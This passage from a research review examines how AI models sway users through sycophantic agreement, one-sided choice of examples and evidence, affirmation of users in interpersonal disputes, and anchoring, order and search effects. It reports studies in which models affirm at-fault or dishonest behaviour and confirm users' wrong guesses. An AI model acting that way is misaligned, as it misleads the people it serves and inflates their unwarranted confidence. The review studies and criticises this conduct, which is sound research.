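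Batista and Griffiths also prove that the sycophantic assistant leaves the average belief across many users exactly where it was:

average of p(h | x₀, x₁) = p(h | x₀)

With the number rules, half of the users name the narrow rule, see a triple that rises by two, and give the narrow rule a probability of 10/11. The other half name the broad rule, and the assistant draws a triple from that. Nine in ten of them see a triple that breaks the narrow rule, so their belief in it falls to zero. The remaining one in ten see a triple that rises by two, and their belief rises to 10/11. The average among those who named the broad rule is therefore 1/11, and the average over everybody is (10/11 + 1/11)/2, or one half, as at the start. A survey that recorded only the average would show no change, even though after three examples almost everyone is certain, half of them of the right rule and half of the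 wrong one.

This result depends on how users choose which hypothesis to mention. If everyone who leaned 60 to 40 towards the narrow rule named that rule, the assistant would give them all examples of it, and their average belief would move towards it. When asked what they think, people probably name their favourite hypothesis most of the time. So when the popular guess is wrong, a sycophantic assistant could move a whole population further from the truth.

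### Wason's puzzle and the positive test

The number rules come from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. Participants knew that 2-4-6 obeyed a hidden rule, and they proposed other triples to work out what it was. Someone who suspected "increasing even numbers" would typically try 8-10-12, learn that it fitted, and feel encouraged. But the rule was just "increasing numbers". To discover this, they would have had to try a triple that their guess ruled out, such as 3-7-12, and few people did.

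In a positive test strategy, people look for cases that should occur if their hypothesis is true. This looks like confirmation bias and sometimes has the same result, but Klayman and Ha argued in 1987 that it can be sensible. When what people are looking for is rare, positive testing is close to the best way to gather information. Suppose one restaurant in 500 serves a particular noodle dish, and you believe that Korean restaurants serve it. Phoning Korean restaurants is a positive test, and it can easily prove you wrong. If you phoned all the non-Korean restaurants instead, you would hear "no" hundreds of times whether or not you were right.

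The strategy fails when the true rule covers everything the guess covers and more. If the guess is "increasing even numbers" and the true rule is "increasing numbers", someone who tests only triples that fit the guess will get a yes every time. Klayman and Ha called these results ambiguous verifications, because they fit the guess and many broader rules equally well. Narrow searches like those Leung and Urminsky studied can go wrong in a similar way, since someone who looks up the risks of caffeine will find some, whatever the evidence as a whole shows.

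In Wason's puzzle, the person chooses the tests and can decide to try an unusual one. A chat user may simply state a belief and leave the assistant to come up with examples. If the assistant picks examples that fit the belief, it does the positive testing for the user, who may not realise that the examples were selected.

### What happened with GPT-5.1

Batista and Griffiths changed the puzzle so that the assistant supplied the triples, and made the hidden rule "all three numbers must be even". Participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely their guess was to be correct. They then got a new triple from GPT-5.1, and guessed and rated again. After one more triple, they made their final guess. The study took about five minutes.

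Batista and Griffiths randomly assigned people to five versions of the assistant. One chose triples that fitted both the person's guess and the true rule, such as 8-10-12 for someone who had guessed "increases by two". Another chose triples that fitted the true rule but broke the guess, such as 2-8-14. A third took random even numbers from a prepared list. The default version had instructions to run the game but none about how to choose triples. The last version, which the table leaves out, also had no instructions about choosing triples, but it had instructions to praise the person's thinking enthusiastically.

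| How the assistant chose its triples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To break the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default, no guidance | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who saw random triples found the rule five times as often as people with the default assistant. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for the gap of 23.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13 to 34), although Batista and Griffiths had not included this comparison in their predictions. They had predicted that fewer people would find the rule with confirming triples than with disconfirming ones, and fewer did, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). The success rate with the default assistant was 8.2 points lower than with disconfirming triples,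 which was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.043), though the two-sided interval just includes zero. Each group had about a hundred people, and only six (5.9%) found the rule with the default assistant, so a few lucky guesses would have changed these smaller comparisons.

The results for confidence are much firmer. Confirming triples raised it and disconfirming triples lowered it, a difference of 30 points. Among people who failed to find the rule, confidence still rose by 10.5 points with confirming triples and fell by 15.8 with disconfirming ones, so the difference wasn't due to more people finding the rule in the disconfirming group.

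People with the default assistant also became more confident, but only by 5.4 points, far less than an ideal reasoner would after two agreeable examples. Their confidence may already have been too high to rise much. Average confidence in the random group fell by 56.8 points on a scale with a minimum of zero, so it must have started at about 57 or higher. If the default group started at a similar level, its average confidence ended above 60, even though 94% of its members had the wrong rule.

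Random triples probably worked much better than triples chosen to prove people wrong because one random triple, such as 18-4-10, can break several wrong rules at once. The triple 2-8-14 breaks "increases by two" but still rises in equal steps, so someone who sees it can switch to "even numbers going up by the same amount", which is also wrong. The scoring was also strict, counting "increasing even numbers" as a failure even if every triple the person had seen increased. If an assistant only contradicts the user's latest guess, what the user sees still depends on that guess.

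More people dropped out when the assistant was less agreeable. In the random group, 16.1% never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. The people who left may have been the ones who were stuck, which would make the random group look more successful than it was. But the dropout is too small to explain the main result. Even if a sixth of the random group had left before guessing and all of them would have failed, the success rate would still be about 25%, four times the default. If everyone who left would have repeated their first rating, confidence would have fallen by about 48 points instead of 57. The dropout may matter more to the companies that make assistants, since people can close an exchange they find frustrating.

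Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default assistant behaves like one instructed to confirm. An equivalence test supports this, but it treated success rates up to 11.9 points apart as equivalent. That margin is wide given the default rate of 5.9%, and even the disconfirming group's 14.1% falls within it. Counting how many of the default assistant's triples fitted the person's guess would provide more direct evidence than similar success rates do.

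The researchers suggest that a model might pick confirming examples because of the two pressures Du described, or because it treats a stated guess as a request for support. They also cite work suggesting that, in the later stages of a model's processing, a user's stated opinion can override what the model has learned. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. GPT-5.1 may also have treated more triples like the first as helpful in a guessing game, in which case we should expect it to respond differently when a person asks about a medicine.

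Flattery seems to have mattered less than the choice of examples. Of the people whose assistant praised them enthusiastically, 11.8% found the rule, which was no worse than with the default assistant. This fits the model, in which compliments have no effect and only the sample of evidence matters.

### Political opinions

A number rule is either right or wrong, and people have little stake in it. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, studied opinions people care about, in three experiments with 3,285 participants. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and people more certain of them. Conversations with disagreeable chatbots, which challenged people's beliefs, reduced both extremity and certainty.

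*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans talked with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot that was told to validate their view, told to question it, or given no instructions, while a control group discussed cats and dogs. Participants rated their position and their certainty before and after the conversation. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and extended the test to abortion, immigration and universal health care.

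The third experiment, which is the most relevant to the model, separated facts from validation. Some agreeable chatbots gave information about the topic, and others only affirmed the person's view. The experiment used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini with 1,183 people. Rathje and colleagues found that the one-sided facts drove the changes in extremity and certainty, while the validation made the conversation enjoyable. The number puzzle gave a similar hint, since praise alone had little effect there. An assistant could therefore drop the compliments, sound neutral, and still make users overconfident through its choice of facts.

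These results don't show that anyone became more wrong, because gun control has no agreed right answer to score people against. Someone who hears three sound arguments for their position has some reason to be surer of it. But if they had started from the opposite position, they would have heard three sound arguments for that one, as their opponents would, and the two sides can't both be entitled to the extra certainty.

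Participants also failed to notice bias in their favour, seeing the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. In the earlier experiment by Sharma, Liao and Xiao, people likewise rated an assistant that took their side as no more biased than a neutral one. The ideal reasoner mistakes a selected sample for a fair one, and these ratings suggest that real users do too.

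### Quarrels and apologies

People increasingly ask assistants about disputes with friends, partners and colleagues, where the assistant has only the user's account. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, use the term "social sycophancy" for replies that affirm the user's actions or self-image. Such a reply can contradict what the user literally said, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant answers "You did what's right for you".

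Cheng and colleagues first measured how often eleven models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, affirmed users' behaviour. One set of test cases consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writers of all these posts to be at fault, but the models affirmed the writer's behaviour in 51% of them on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful or dishonest actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. The summary figure, that AI affirmed users "49% more often than humans", appears to be a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase, since the human rate for the Reddit posts was zero because of how they were selected, and a relative increase from zero cannot be calculated.

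Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested how such replies affect people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the forum and read either a reply that took their side or one that agreed with the community's verdict. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with either a sycophantic or a critical assistant. Those with the sycophantic assistant rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26). They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger in the imagined quarrels, up to two points for being in the right, perhaps because people had no memories of their own to weigh against the reply.

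The letters that participants wrote to the other person showed the same pattern. 75% of those who had received a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received a sycophantic one. Rating an intention on a scale commits participants to nothing, so the letters are a useful check, although nobody had to send one.

Cheng and colleagues also found that the sycophantic replies were much less likely to mention the other person's perspective. In a quarrel, that perspective is the evidence most likely to change the user's mind, so leaving it out has much the same effect as showing someone only triples that fit their guess.

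It made no significant difference whether the reply sounded warm and human or neutral and mechanical, or whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI, even though they trusted the supposed AI less. People who thought the adviser was objective were more strongly affected, and participants often described sycophantic assistants as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions.

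The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral group. Cheng and colleagues had found that readers often took a "neutral" reply as quiet approval. Without a neutral group, the one-point difference could mean that agreement made people more self-righteous, that criticism made them humbler, or both. The "right" answer also came from an internet forum's verdict, and all the participants were in the United States, where people may expect different things from an apology than people elsewhere do.

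### Does disagreement lower confidence as much as agreement raises it?

If agreement raised confidence as much as disagreement lowered it, an assistant that sometimes agreed and sometimes objected would do little damage overall. An experiment on self-diagnosis seems at first to show that agreement and disagreement change confidence by different amounts.

In an online experiment reported in *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) gave each of 81 people eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms. For each description, participants chose one of three diagnoses, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, heard a recommendation from what they took to be an AI, and then chose and rated again. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance, and for each person half agreed with the first choice and half contradicted it. Confidence rose by 0.96 points after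 agreement and fell by only 0.09 after contradiction. As in the quarrels, whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no difference.

The participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of the trials in which the AI contradicted them, compared with 1.2% when it agreed, so they did not ignore its objections. When they switched, their second confidence rating applied to a different diagnosis from the first. Someone could start out fairly sure of a migraine, hear a case for sinusitis and end up fairly sure of sinusitis, and their confidence score would stay the same even though they had changed their mind.

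A person with no bias could produce these numbers. Suppose someone gives three diagnoses probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, and consults an adviser who names the right one 60% of the time and each wrong one 20% of the time. If the adviser agrees with the first choice, its probability rises to 75%. If the adviser names the second diagnosis instead, Bayes' rule gives 50% for the second, 33% for the first and 17% for the third. The person should then switch to the second diagnosis, with the same 50% confidence they had in the first. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues present their results as confirmation bias, but unequal changes in confidence don't establish it when people are free to change their answer. Testing for the bias would require asking people how likely their original diagnosis is, before and after the advice, and comparing the change with what the adviser's accuracy justifies.

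The study is also limited by its participants, who came mostly from the researchers' extended personal networks. None of the diagnoses counted as correct, so the study could not show that anyone became more wrong. But the rise in confidence after agreement was certainly unjustified, because the recommendation depended only on what the person had already chosen, as in the model by Batista and Griffiths, and so contained no information about the patient.

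Earlier research that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues review gives better grounds for thinking that agreement and disagreement have unequal effects. In one experiment, people could adjust a bet on their own judgement after seeing a partner's. Agreement raised the bets more than disagreement lowered them, and people paid attention to how strongly the partner held an opinion only when the partner agreed. Agreement can also entrench experts' mistakes. This happened when an AI system repeated a pathologist's own mistaken estimate of how much of a sample was tumour, an effect the researchers call false confirmation.

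However, disagreement did lower certainty in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, and disconfirming triples cut confidence by 20 points in the number puzzle. The difference may lie in what the assistant offers. The number puzzle gave people a counterexample that disproved their guess, and a chatbot that argues for several turns can present a lot of counter-evidence. The voice in the diagnosis study offered two or three sentences in favour of an alternative, which gave people another answer to be confident in.

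How much an assistant's agreement should raise a user's confidence depends on how often it agrees with people who are wrong. Batista and Griffiths cite 2025 tests by Wang and colleagues in which models from seven families agreed with a user's incorrect belief 63.7% of the time on average, ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. If an assistant with that average rate also agrees with 95% of correct beliefs, a user who is 50% sure should become only 60% sure after it agrees. If it agreed with only 10% of wrong beliefs, the user should become 90% sure.

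An objection from the agreeable assistant is much stronger evidence than its agreement. It objects to 5% of correct beliefs and about 36% of incorrect ones, so a user who was 50% sure of a belief should be only about 12% sure after an objection. People who use a sycophantic assistant would therefore do well to give little weight to its agreement and take its rare objections seriously. In the experiments, however, participants tended to trust the assistant that agreed with them and to call the one that objected biased.

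## Do first answers, order and wording anchor users?

First answers, order and wording all influence people in some experiments, but there is less evidence than for confirmation bias. Nobody appears to have run the classic anchoring experiment on people chatting freely with a current assistant. The nearest evidence comes from shoppers reading AI summaries, doctors diagnosing with a model's help, and people making set choices in a scripted chat. Anchoring is also hard to distinguish from reasonable updating, because an assistant's first answer usually contains information that should move people towards it.

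### How researchers measure anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman (1974) rigged a wheel of fortune numbered from 0 to 100 to stop at either 10 or 65. Participants watched it spin, said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number it landed on, and then gave their own estimate. The typical estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. In *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, Collins (2025) points out that the wheel matters because people may reasonably suspect that a number is a hint if an experimenter simply mentions it, but a wheel spin has nothing to do with the United Nations.

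The anchoring index expresses the strength of the effect as a single number:

index = (median estimate with high anchor − median estimate with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors.

The index comes from a method Jacowitz and Kahneman described in 1995 in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. They first asked a calibration group to estimate each quantity without an anchor, then set the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. For the length of the Mississippi River, the anchors were 70 and 2,000 miles, according to *What have I just done?*, so an index of 0.5 would mean the two medians were 965 miles apart. The calibration group's estimates also show whether one anchor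 has a stronger effect than the other, which the index alone can't show.

The traditional explanation of anchoring is that people start from the anchor and adjust too little. If so, people in a hurry should stay closer to it. Rebholz, Seida and Papenmeier, in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no such effect in four studies with 898 participants. In the two studies that departed from the classic procedure, anchoring disappeared. This is a reason for caution in applying anchoring research to chat, where users are not asked to judge whether the true value is above or below a given number.

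### Three anchors in a conversation

Suppose a driver asks an assistant whether £900 is too much for a new clutch, and it replies that most garages charge about £600. The driver has asked it about cars before and found it reliable. The £900 in the question, the £600 in the answer and the driver's first impression of the assistant could each act as an anchor.

| Anchor | What it could pull | An experiment that would show it |
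|---|---|---|
| The user's number or guess | The price the user finally considers fair | Randomly give users a low or high number to put in the question, keep the assistant's reply the same, and compare final estimates |
| The assistant's first answer | The user's estimate, even after more evidence arrives | Randomly vary the first figure, then show everyone the same further quotes |
| The first impression of reliability | How closely the user follows later answers | Give everyone equally many right and wrong answers, with the errors early for half of them and late for the rest, then compare how they treat the next answer |

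The reply has to stay the same in the experiment on the user's number because a user's guess can also steer the assistant, as Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, examined with simulated patients. (Models' own searches are open to anchoring too, according to *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026).)

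There is little evidence on how a user's first answer affects the same user's later judgement. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examines 206 trials in which a person's initial answer to a puzzle differed from the AI's. Each extra point of initial confidence, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. But only 27 people took part, the analysis was exploratory, and confidence was not randomly assigned. The result also may not reflect anchoring, because it is reasonable for people to change their answers less often when they are more confident.

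*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 572 participants decided how to split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and a control group with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed how people split the money. However, those who got advice had first named a preferred figure, while the control group decided directly. If naming a figure ties people to it, this could have hidden an effect of the advice. Adding a group that named a figure but discussed it with nobody would test this.

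### When the assistant answers first

The most careful test of whether an assistant's first answer anchors users is *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, in which Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US physicians diagnose written cases with a customised version of GPT-4 in the winter of 2024–25. Some saw the model's assessment before giving their own, and the others saw it afterwards and could then revise. Physicians scored 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% without AI. The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). Physicians who saw the AI's assessment first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and the next steps (1.1 to 16).

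If the model's first answer anchored these physicians, it probably helped them, because the model alone averaged 87% and its answers were usually good. To find harm, researchers would need to compare the two orders on cases that the model got wrong. The trial also compares one possible anchor with another, because the physicians who answered first could anchor on their own diagnoses, which the model tended to repeat once it had seen them.

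*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* includes an experiment in which physicians made a diagnosis, saw a model's output and then made a second diagnosis. When the output was biased, the second diagnosis was often the same or worse, and showing physicians the model's reasoning did not help. The reported odds ratio is 46, but its confidence interval runs from 6 to almost 5,900, which is too wide to tell how large the effect is. An unchanged diagnosis may also mean that the physician ignored the model.

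*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for the same problem in real consultations. A classifier did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans also did not differ significantly between the two groups. This is good evidence that physicians did not copy the chatbot wholesale, though the study could have missed a mild influence in a minority of cases.

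Researchers can easily produce something that looks like anchoring. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) asked 77 online workers to rate chatbot replies for readability and coherence. Some workers also saw a reference reply with a score of 100. When workers rated both qualities on one screen, those who saw the reference gave an average rating of 72.9, compared with 58.9 for the others. In most cases, the reference also made raters agree more with one another.

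But the workers could use any numbers they liked, so the score of 100 gave them a scale they otherwise had to invent, and using it was hardly an error. The study used only one anchor value, so we can't calculate an index, and Santhanam and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the number from that of the reference text. The chatbots were primitive by today's standards, but the problem still matters for anyone who asks people to rate an assistant's replies.

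### Does the order of sources matter?

The clearest recent evidence of an order effect comes from online shopping. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four products from Amazon, including a camera and a dog leash. Participants read the product description, then either an AI summary of customer reviews or some of the reviews, and then the other. After each stage, they rated the product and how likely they were to buy it for a friend. The researchers changed a few words in each summary to make positive and negative versions, so the summary sometimes contradicted the reviews.

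Whichever source people saw first, the AI summary or the user reviews, anchored their judgement, and only the reviews could shift a judgement that was already anchored. AI summaries had more influence when they came first, while reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants said they found the reviews more helpful, and they often underestimated how much the summaries had affected them.

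Part of this pattern could be reasonable. Someone who has just read the reviews learns little from a summary of them, so their rating should change less. The final ratings are a better test, because by then both groups have read the same material and should agree on average. The result matters for search engines that put an AI summary above the links, although these shoppers read a fixed text and could not ask follow-up questions.

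*Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment with 289 people on whether the position of a numerical anchor affects estimates. Estimates were closer to the anchor when it came before the background information than when it came after. The study uses "anchoring index" for a different quantity from the usual one, and a low score on it means strong anchoring. The paper reports an effect size of 0.52, but its averages and spreads imply about 0.79.

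A larger study provides weaker evidence of an order effect than its summary suggests. In *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) gave 483 people a page of search results and an AI-generated podcast on a contested topic, such as gun control or whether obesity is a disease. Half began with the podcast and half with the search results. Wang and colleagues report that people who began with the podcast changed their attitudes more (p = 0.034). But they also say the order mainly affected baseline attitudes, and the order can't have caused that difference because they measured those attitudes before anyone heard or read anything.

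The outcomes were nearly the same in both groups. Attitudes flipped to the other side for 17.7% of those who heard the podcast first and 15.4% of those who saw the search results first, and about 41% of each group did not change. Each person's podcast and search results had the same slant, so the order had little chance to matter. A stronger test would pair a podcast favoring one side with search results favoring the other.

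### Wording, and the effort of a chat

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, studied the framing effect and status quo bias, the tendency to stay with the current option. Their 1,648 participants each chatted with a bot and then made one decision. In one problem, an accident has trapped 100 people in a tunnel. Some participants chose between saving 25 people for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Others chose between the same options, described as 75 certain deaths and a one-in-four chance that nobody would die.

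Before the decision, half of the participants answered easy yes-or-no questions, for instance about music. The other half had a demanding chat in which they compared several artists and had to memorise the last artist's details. The bot described the artists' pay and ratings relative to one another. The table gives the size of each bias as Cohen's h, which measures the difference between two proportions. If 50% of one group picks an option, an h of 0.2 means that about 60% of the other group picks it, and an h of 0.73 means about 83% do.

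| Decision | Bias | After an easy chat | After a demanding chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue plan: lives saved or lost | Framing | 0.21 | 0.73 |
| Restaurant: distance in miles or minutes | Framing | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Transport: with or without an environmental message | Framing | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Dividing a budget | Status quo | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Choosing an investment | Status quo | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Choosing a college job | Status quo | 0.46 | 0.58 |

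In Pilli and Nallur's study, status quo bias appeared in two of the three problems, whichever chat preceded them. Framing effects were significant in two problems, but only after the demanding chat. Pilli and Nallur conclude that mental effort makes people more open to framing.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the published confidence intervals are about half as wide as they should be for groups of this size. With around 44 people in each group, the standard error is √(2/44), or 0.21, for a single h and 0.30 for the difference between two. The increase is 1.7 standard errors for the rescue plan (p ≈ 0.08) and 1.1 for transport (p ≈ 0.25). The transport problem also does not test wording alone, because the environmental message gave one group something to consider that the other group did not see.

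The researchers also used language models to predict what each participant would choose. Given the participant's demographic details and the chat up to that point, GPT-4.1 was right 48% to 76% of the time, depending on the problem, compared with an average of 50% for random guessing. Including the chat raised its accuracy from 47% to 63% for the transport problem and from 62% to 76% for the investment problem, but did not improve it for the other four. Accuracy hardly changed when the researchers replaced participants' replies with random text, so the models were not detecting signs of bias in what people wrote.

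Simulated participants can also show larger framing effects than real people. For the rescue plan after an easy chat, the effect was 1.77 with GPT-4.1 and 0.21 with real people. The newer GPT-5 was mostly worse than GPT-4.1 at reproducing which problems produced a bias. Experimenters therefore can't yet replace human participants with models in this kind of research. Pilli and Nallur warn against extending their results to anchoring or confirmation bias.

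An assistant may even introduce a bias of this kind. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) tested the decoy effect, in which adding an unattractive option makes a similar but better one more popular. The decoy had no effect on people without a language model, contrary to earlier studies. But it did influence people with one, and the team doesn't know why.

### Reasonable trust or anchoring?

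Suppose the driver had guessed £800 for the clutch, heard £600 from the assistant and settled on £650. The driver moved £150 of the £200 towards the assistant's answer, or 75% of the way. Researchers call this fraction the weight of advice:

w = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), this is the only common measure of reliance that can be extended to numerical estimates. Other measures count how often people agree with the AI, including when they would have given the same answer anyway.

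If an experimenter randomly varies the assistant's figure and everyone gives it the same weight, the anchoring index equals that weight. The index therefore can't tell trust from bias, because it shows how far people moved but not how far they should have. If the user's errors and the assistant's are independent and neither leans in one direction, the most accurate weight is

w* = σᵤ² / (σᵤ² + σₐ²)

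where σᵤ and σₐ are the typical sizes of the user's and the assistant's errors. If the driver is typically wrong by £200 and the assistant by £100, w* is 0.8. The driver's 75% was slightly too little. For the wheel of fortune w* is zero, so an index of 0.36 was pure bias, but the same index with this assistant would mean that people trusted it far too little.

Collins uses a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues to show how researchers can confuse the two. Crowdworkers predicted whether students would pass a class, with help from an AI model. The researchers told them the model was 85% accurate and chose practice examples to match. In the main task, the researchers reversed some of the model's predictions, which lowered its accuracy to 58%. Workers often followed the wrong predictions, and Rastogi and colleagues called this anchoring.

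A worker who is right 65% of the time alone should follow the model when they disagree if it really is 85% accurate. Assuming the two make their mistakes independently, the model would be right in about 75% of such disagreements. At 58% accuracy, it would be right in only about 43% of them. The workers' mistake came from what the researchers had told them. Collins also notes that whatever made people resist the model's wrong answers made them resist its right ones too. He thinks people more often move too little towards AI advice than too much, and cites a review of 106 studies in which teams of people and AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone.

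A first impression of reliability becomes an anchor if people keep it after seeing enough evidence against it. To test this, researchers must let people find out during the main task which answers were wrong. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people change their beliefs after AI recommendations, suggests that future studies provide this feedback to see whether people learn how accurate the AI is or carry on as before out of inertia.

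The simplest way to test whether a first answer anchors users is to withdraw it. The assistant could say that its £600 figure was for a different car, and any remaining effect on the driver's estimate would be anchoring. Researchers could also vary the assistant's accuracy and make sure users know how accurate it is. Reasonable trust should rise and fall with accuracy, whereas anchoring should persist even when the answer is worthless.

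Someone who sticks with a first answer may also be showing confirmation bias. Martínez and Martínez (2026), in *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, explain the difference using doctors whose patients suggest a diagnosis. Anchoring leads the doctor to give the suggestion too much weight at the start, while confirmation bias leads the doctor to then look for evidence that supports it. They recommend comparing meaningful suggestions with arbitrary cues, such as telling a patient "you are the 47th patient today", and asking some doctors for their own hypothesis before the cue and others after it. The number 47 might shift a doctor's estimate of risk but seems unlikely to make the doctor favour migraine over sinusitis, so this comparison suits numerical judgements best.

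They also recommend recording which tests doctors order next, and a chat log provides the same kind of evidence. If the driver uses every follow-up question to look for support for £600, that suggests confirmation bias. If the questions are balanced but the final estimate is still closer to £600 than the replies justify, anchoring is the better explanation.

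## Does the assistant carry the user's starting point into its own search and answers?

A driver who asks an assistant whether £900 is too much for a new clutch doesn't see what the assistant searches for. It might search for "clutch replacement cost" or "£900 clutch overpriced", or not search at all. If the driver's suspicion gets into the queries, the answer can be one-sided, even though the driver chose only the wording of one message. In recent tests, this happened a lot with some models and not noticeably with others. A user's wrong guess cut the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by 42 percentage points but had no detectable effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

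### Queries the user never sees

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of the users' messages had more than 20 words, while almost all of the assistants' search queries had fewer than 15. An assistant that searched typically sent two to four queries per message, depending on the product. It took some of the words in these queries from earlier in the conversation and from results it had already found. The shorter queries could keep or omit a premise in the user's message.

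Assistants also differ in how often they search. When Amani and colleagues sent the same 1,000 messages to several models, GPT-5.3-chat ran a search for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. On the messages for which each model searched, search raised GPT's factual accuracy score from 2.81 to 3.50 out of 5, but Claude's score was lower with search (3.29) than without (3.41). *Answer Bubbles* (2026), which compared search systems on 11,000 real queries, found that an assistant's summary can amplify the skew in its choice of sources.

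### Ten models in invented worlds

To find out where a bias enters, researchers need to know the right answer and which side each document supports. Xiao and Yu, of Amazon Web Services, controlled both in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* by having a program write 1,000 small "worlds" of 19 to 29 documents each. The documents were typically 17 or 18 words long and described made-up people and events, so models could not answer from memory. Ten models had one tool that returned up to three search results with short snippets and another that opened a document in full. Xiao and Yu recorded the models' queries, the documents they found and opened, and their final answers, which other language models graded.

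One set of worlds tested the effect of search result order. A typical question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The first page of results always had one document naming the right person, one naming the wrong person and one that was irrelevant, and only the order of the correct and misleading documents changed. Putting the misleading document first increased wrong answers in nine models, by between 7.6 points for GLM-5 and 66 points for MiniMax M2.5. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, returned too many empty replies to show even the direction of the effect. When the prompt contained all the evidence in full, order had a detectable effect on only one of the ten models, Qwen3-Next, where wrong answers increased by 7.5 points.

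Searching itself may not have made the models sensitive to order, because the two conditions also differed in how much evidence the models had. Models that searched could make only three tool calls. A model that searched once and opened both relevant documents had one document supporting each name and little reason to prefer either. (Another model, shown pairs of these texts without the question, could tell the two kinds apart only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.) Models that were given all the documents had three supporting the right name and two supporting the wrong one, so they could go with the majority.

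Admitting uncertainty is a good response to a tie, and GLM-5 declined to choose in 89% of its trials. GPT-5.6 Sol declined in only 8%, and putting the misleading document first raised its wrong answers by 45.5 points. The ranking was uninformative in these worlds, so trusting the top result was no better than guessing. The size of the effect also varied with the set-up. For Opus 5, it was 26 points in the main experiment, but 7 and 36 points in two earlier versions with different search rules.

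Earlier searches in a conversation can also keep a model pursuing an unproductive line of research. Xiao and Yu gave models a fabricated record of either ten searches that led to a dead end or ten irrelevant ones, then checked whether the models found the productive line of documents. Qwen3-Next found it in 87% of trials after the irrelevant searches and 23.5% after the dead end. The rate fell by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points for seven other models and did not fall for MiniMax.

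The researchers compare this to the sunk cost effect, people's reluctance to abandon something they have invested in. However, describing the record as another assistant's notes instead of the model's own work made no detectable difference. The models were probably continuing a pattern in the text rather than defending an investment. This suggests that starting a new chat may help users when a long search has made no progress.

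### Not found, not opened or not enough

The most relevant test of a biased question included a wrong guess from the user. In one world, the user asked who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables, suggested Maren Corvane, said they were unsure and asked the assistant to check. The correct answer was Dagny Vantiel. Three documents supported each name, but those for Vantiel were first-hand records from the time, while those for Corvane were written later, so a careful reader had grounds to choose Vantiel.

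A user's wrong guess can lead to a wrong answer in three ways. The model may never find the counter-evidence, may see it in the results but not open it, or may open it and still answer incorrectly. The table shows how often each model found and opened at least one document with counter-evidence, first without a guess and then with a wrong one. The last column covers only trials with a wrong guess in which the model opened counter-evidence.

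| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Found counter-evidence | Opened counter-evidence | Followed the wrong guess after opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
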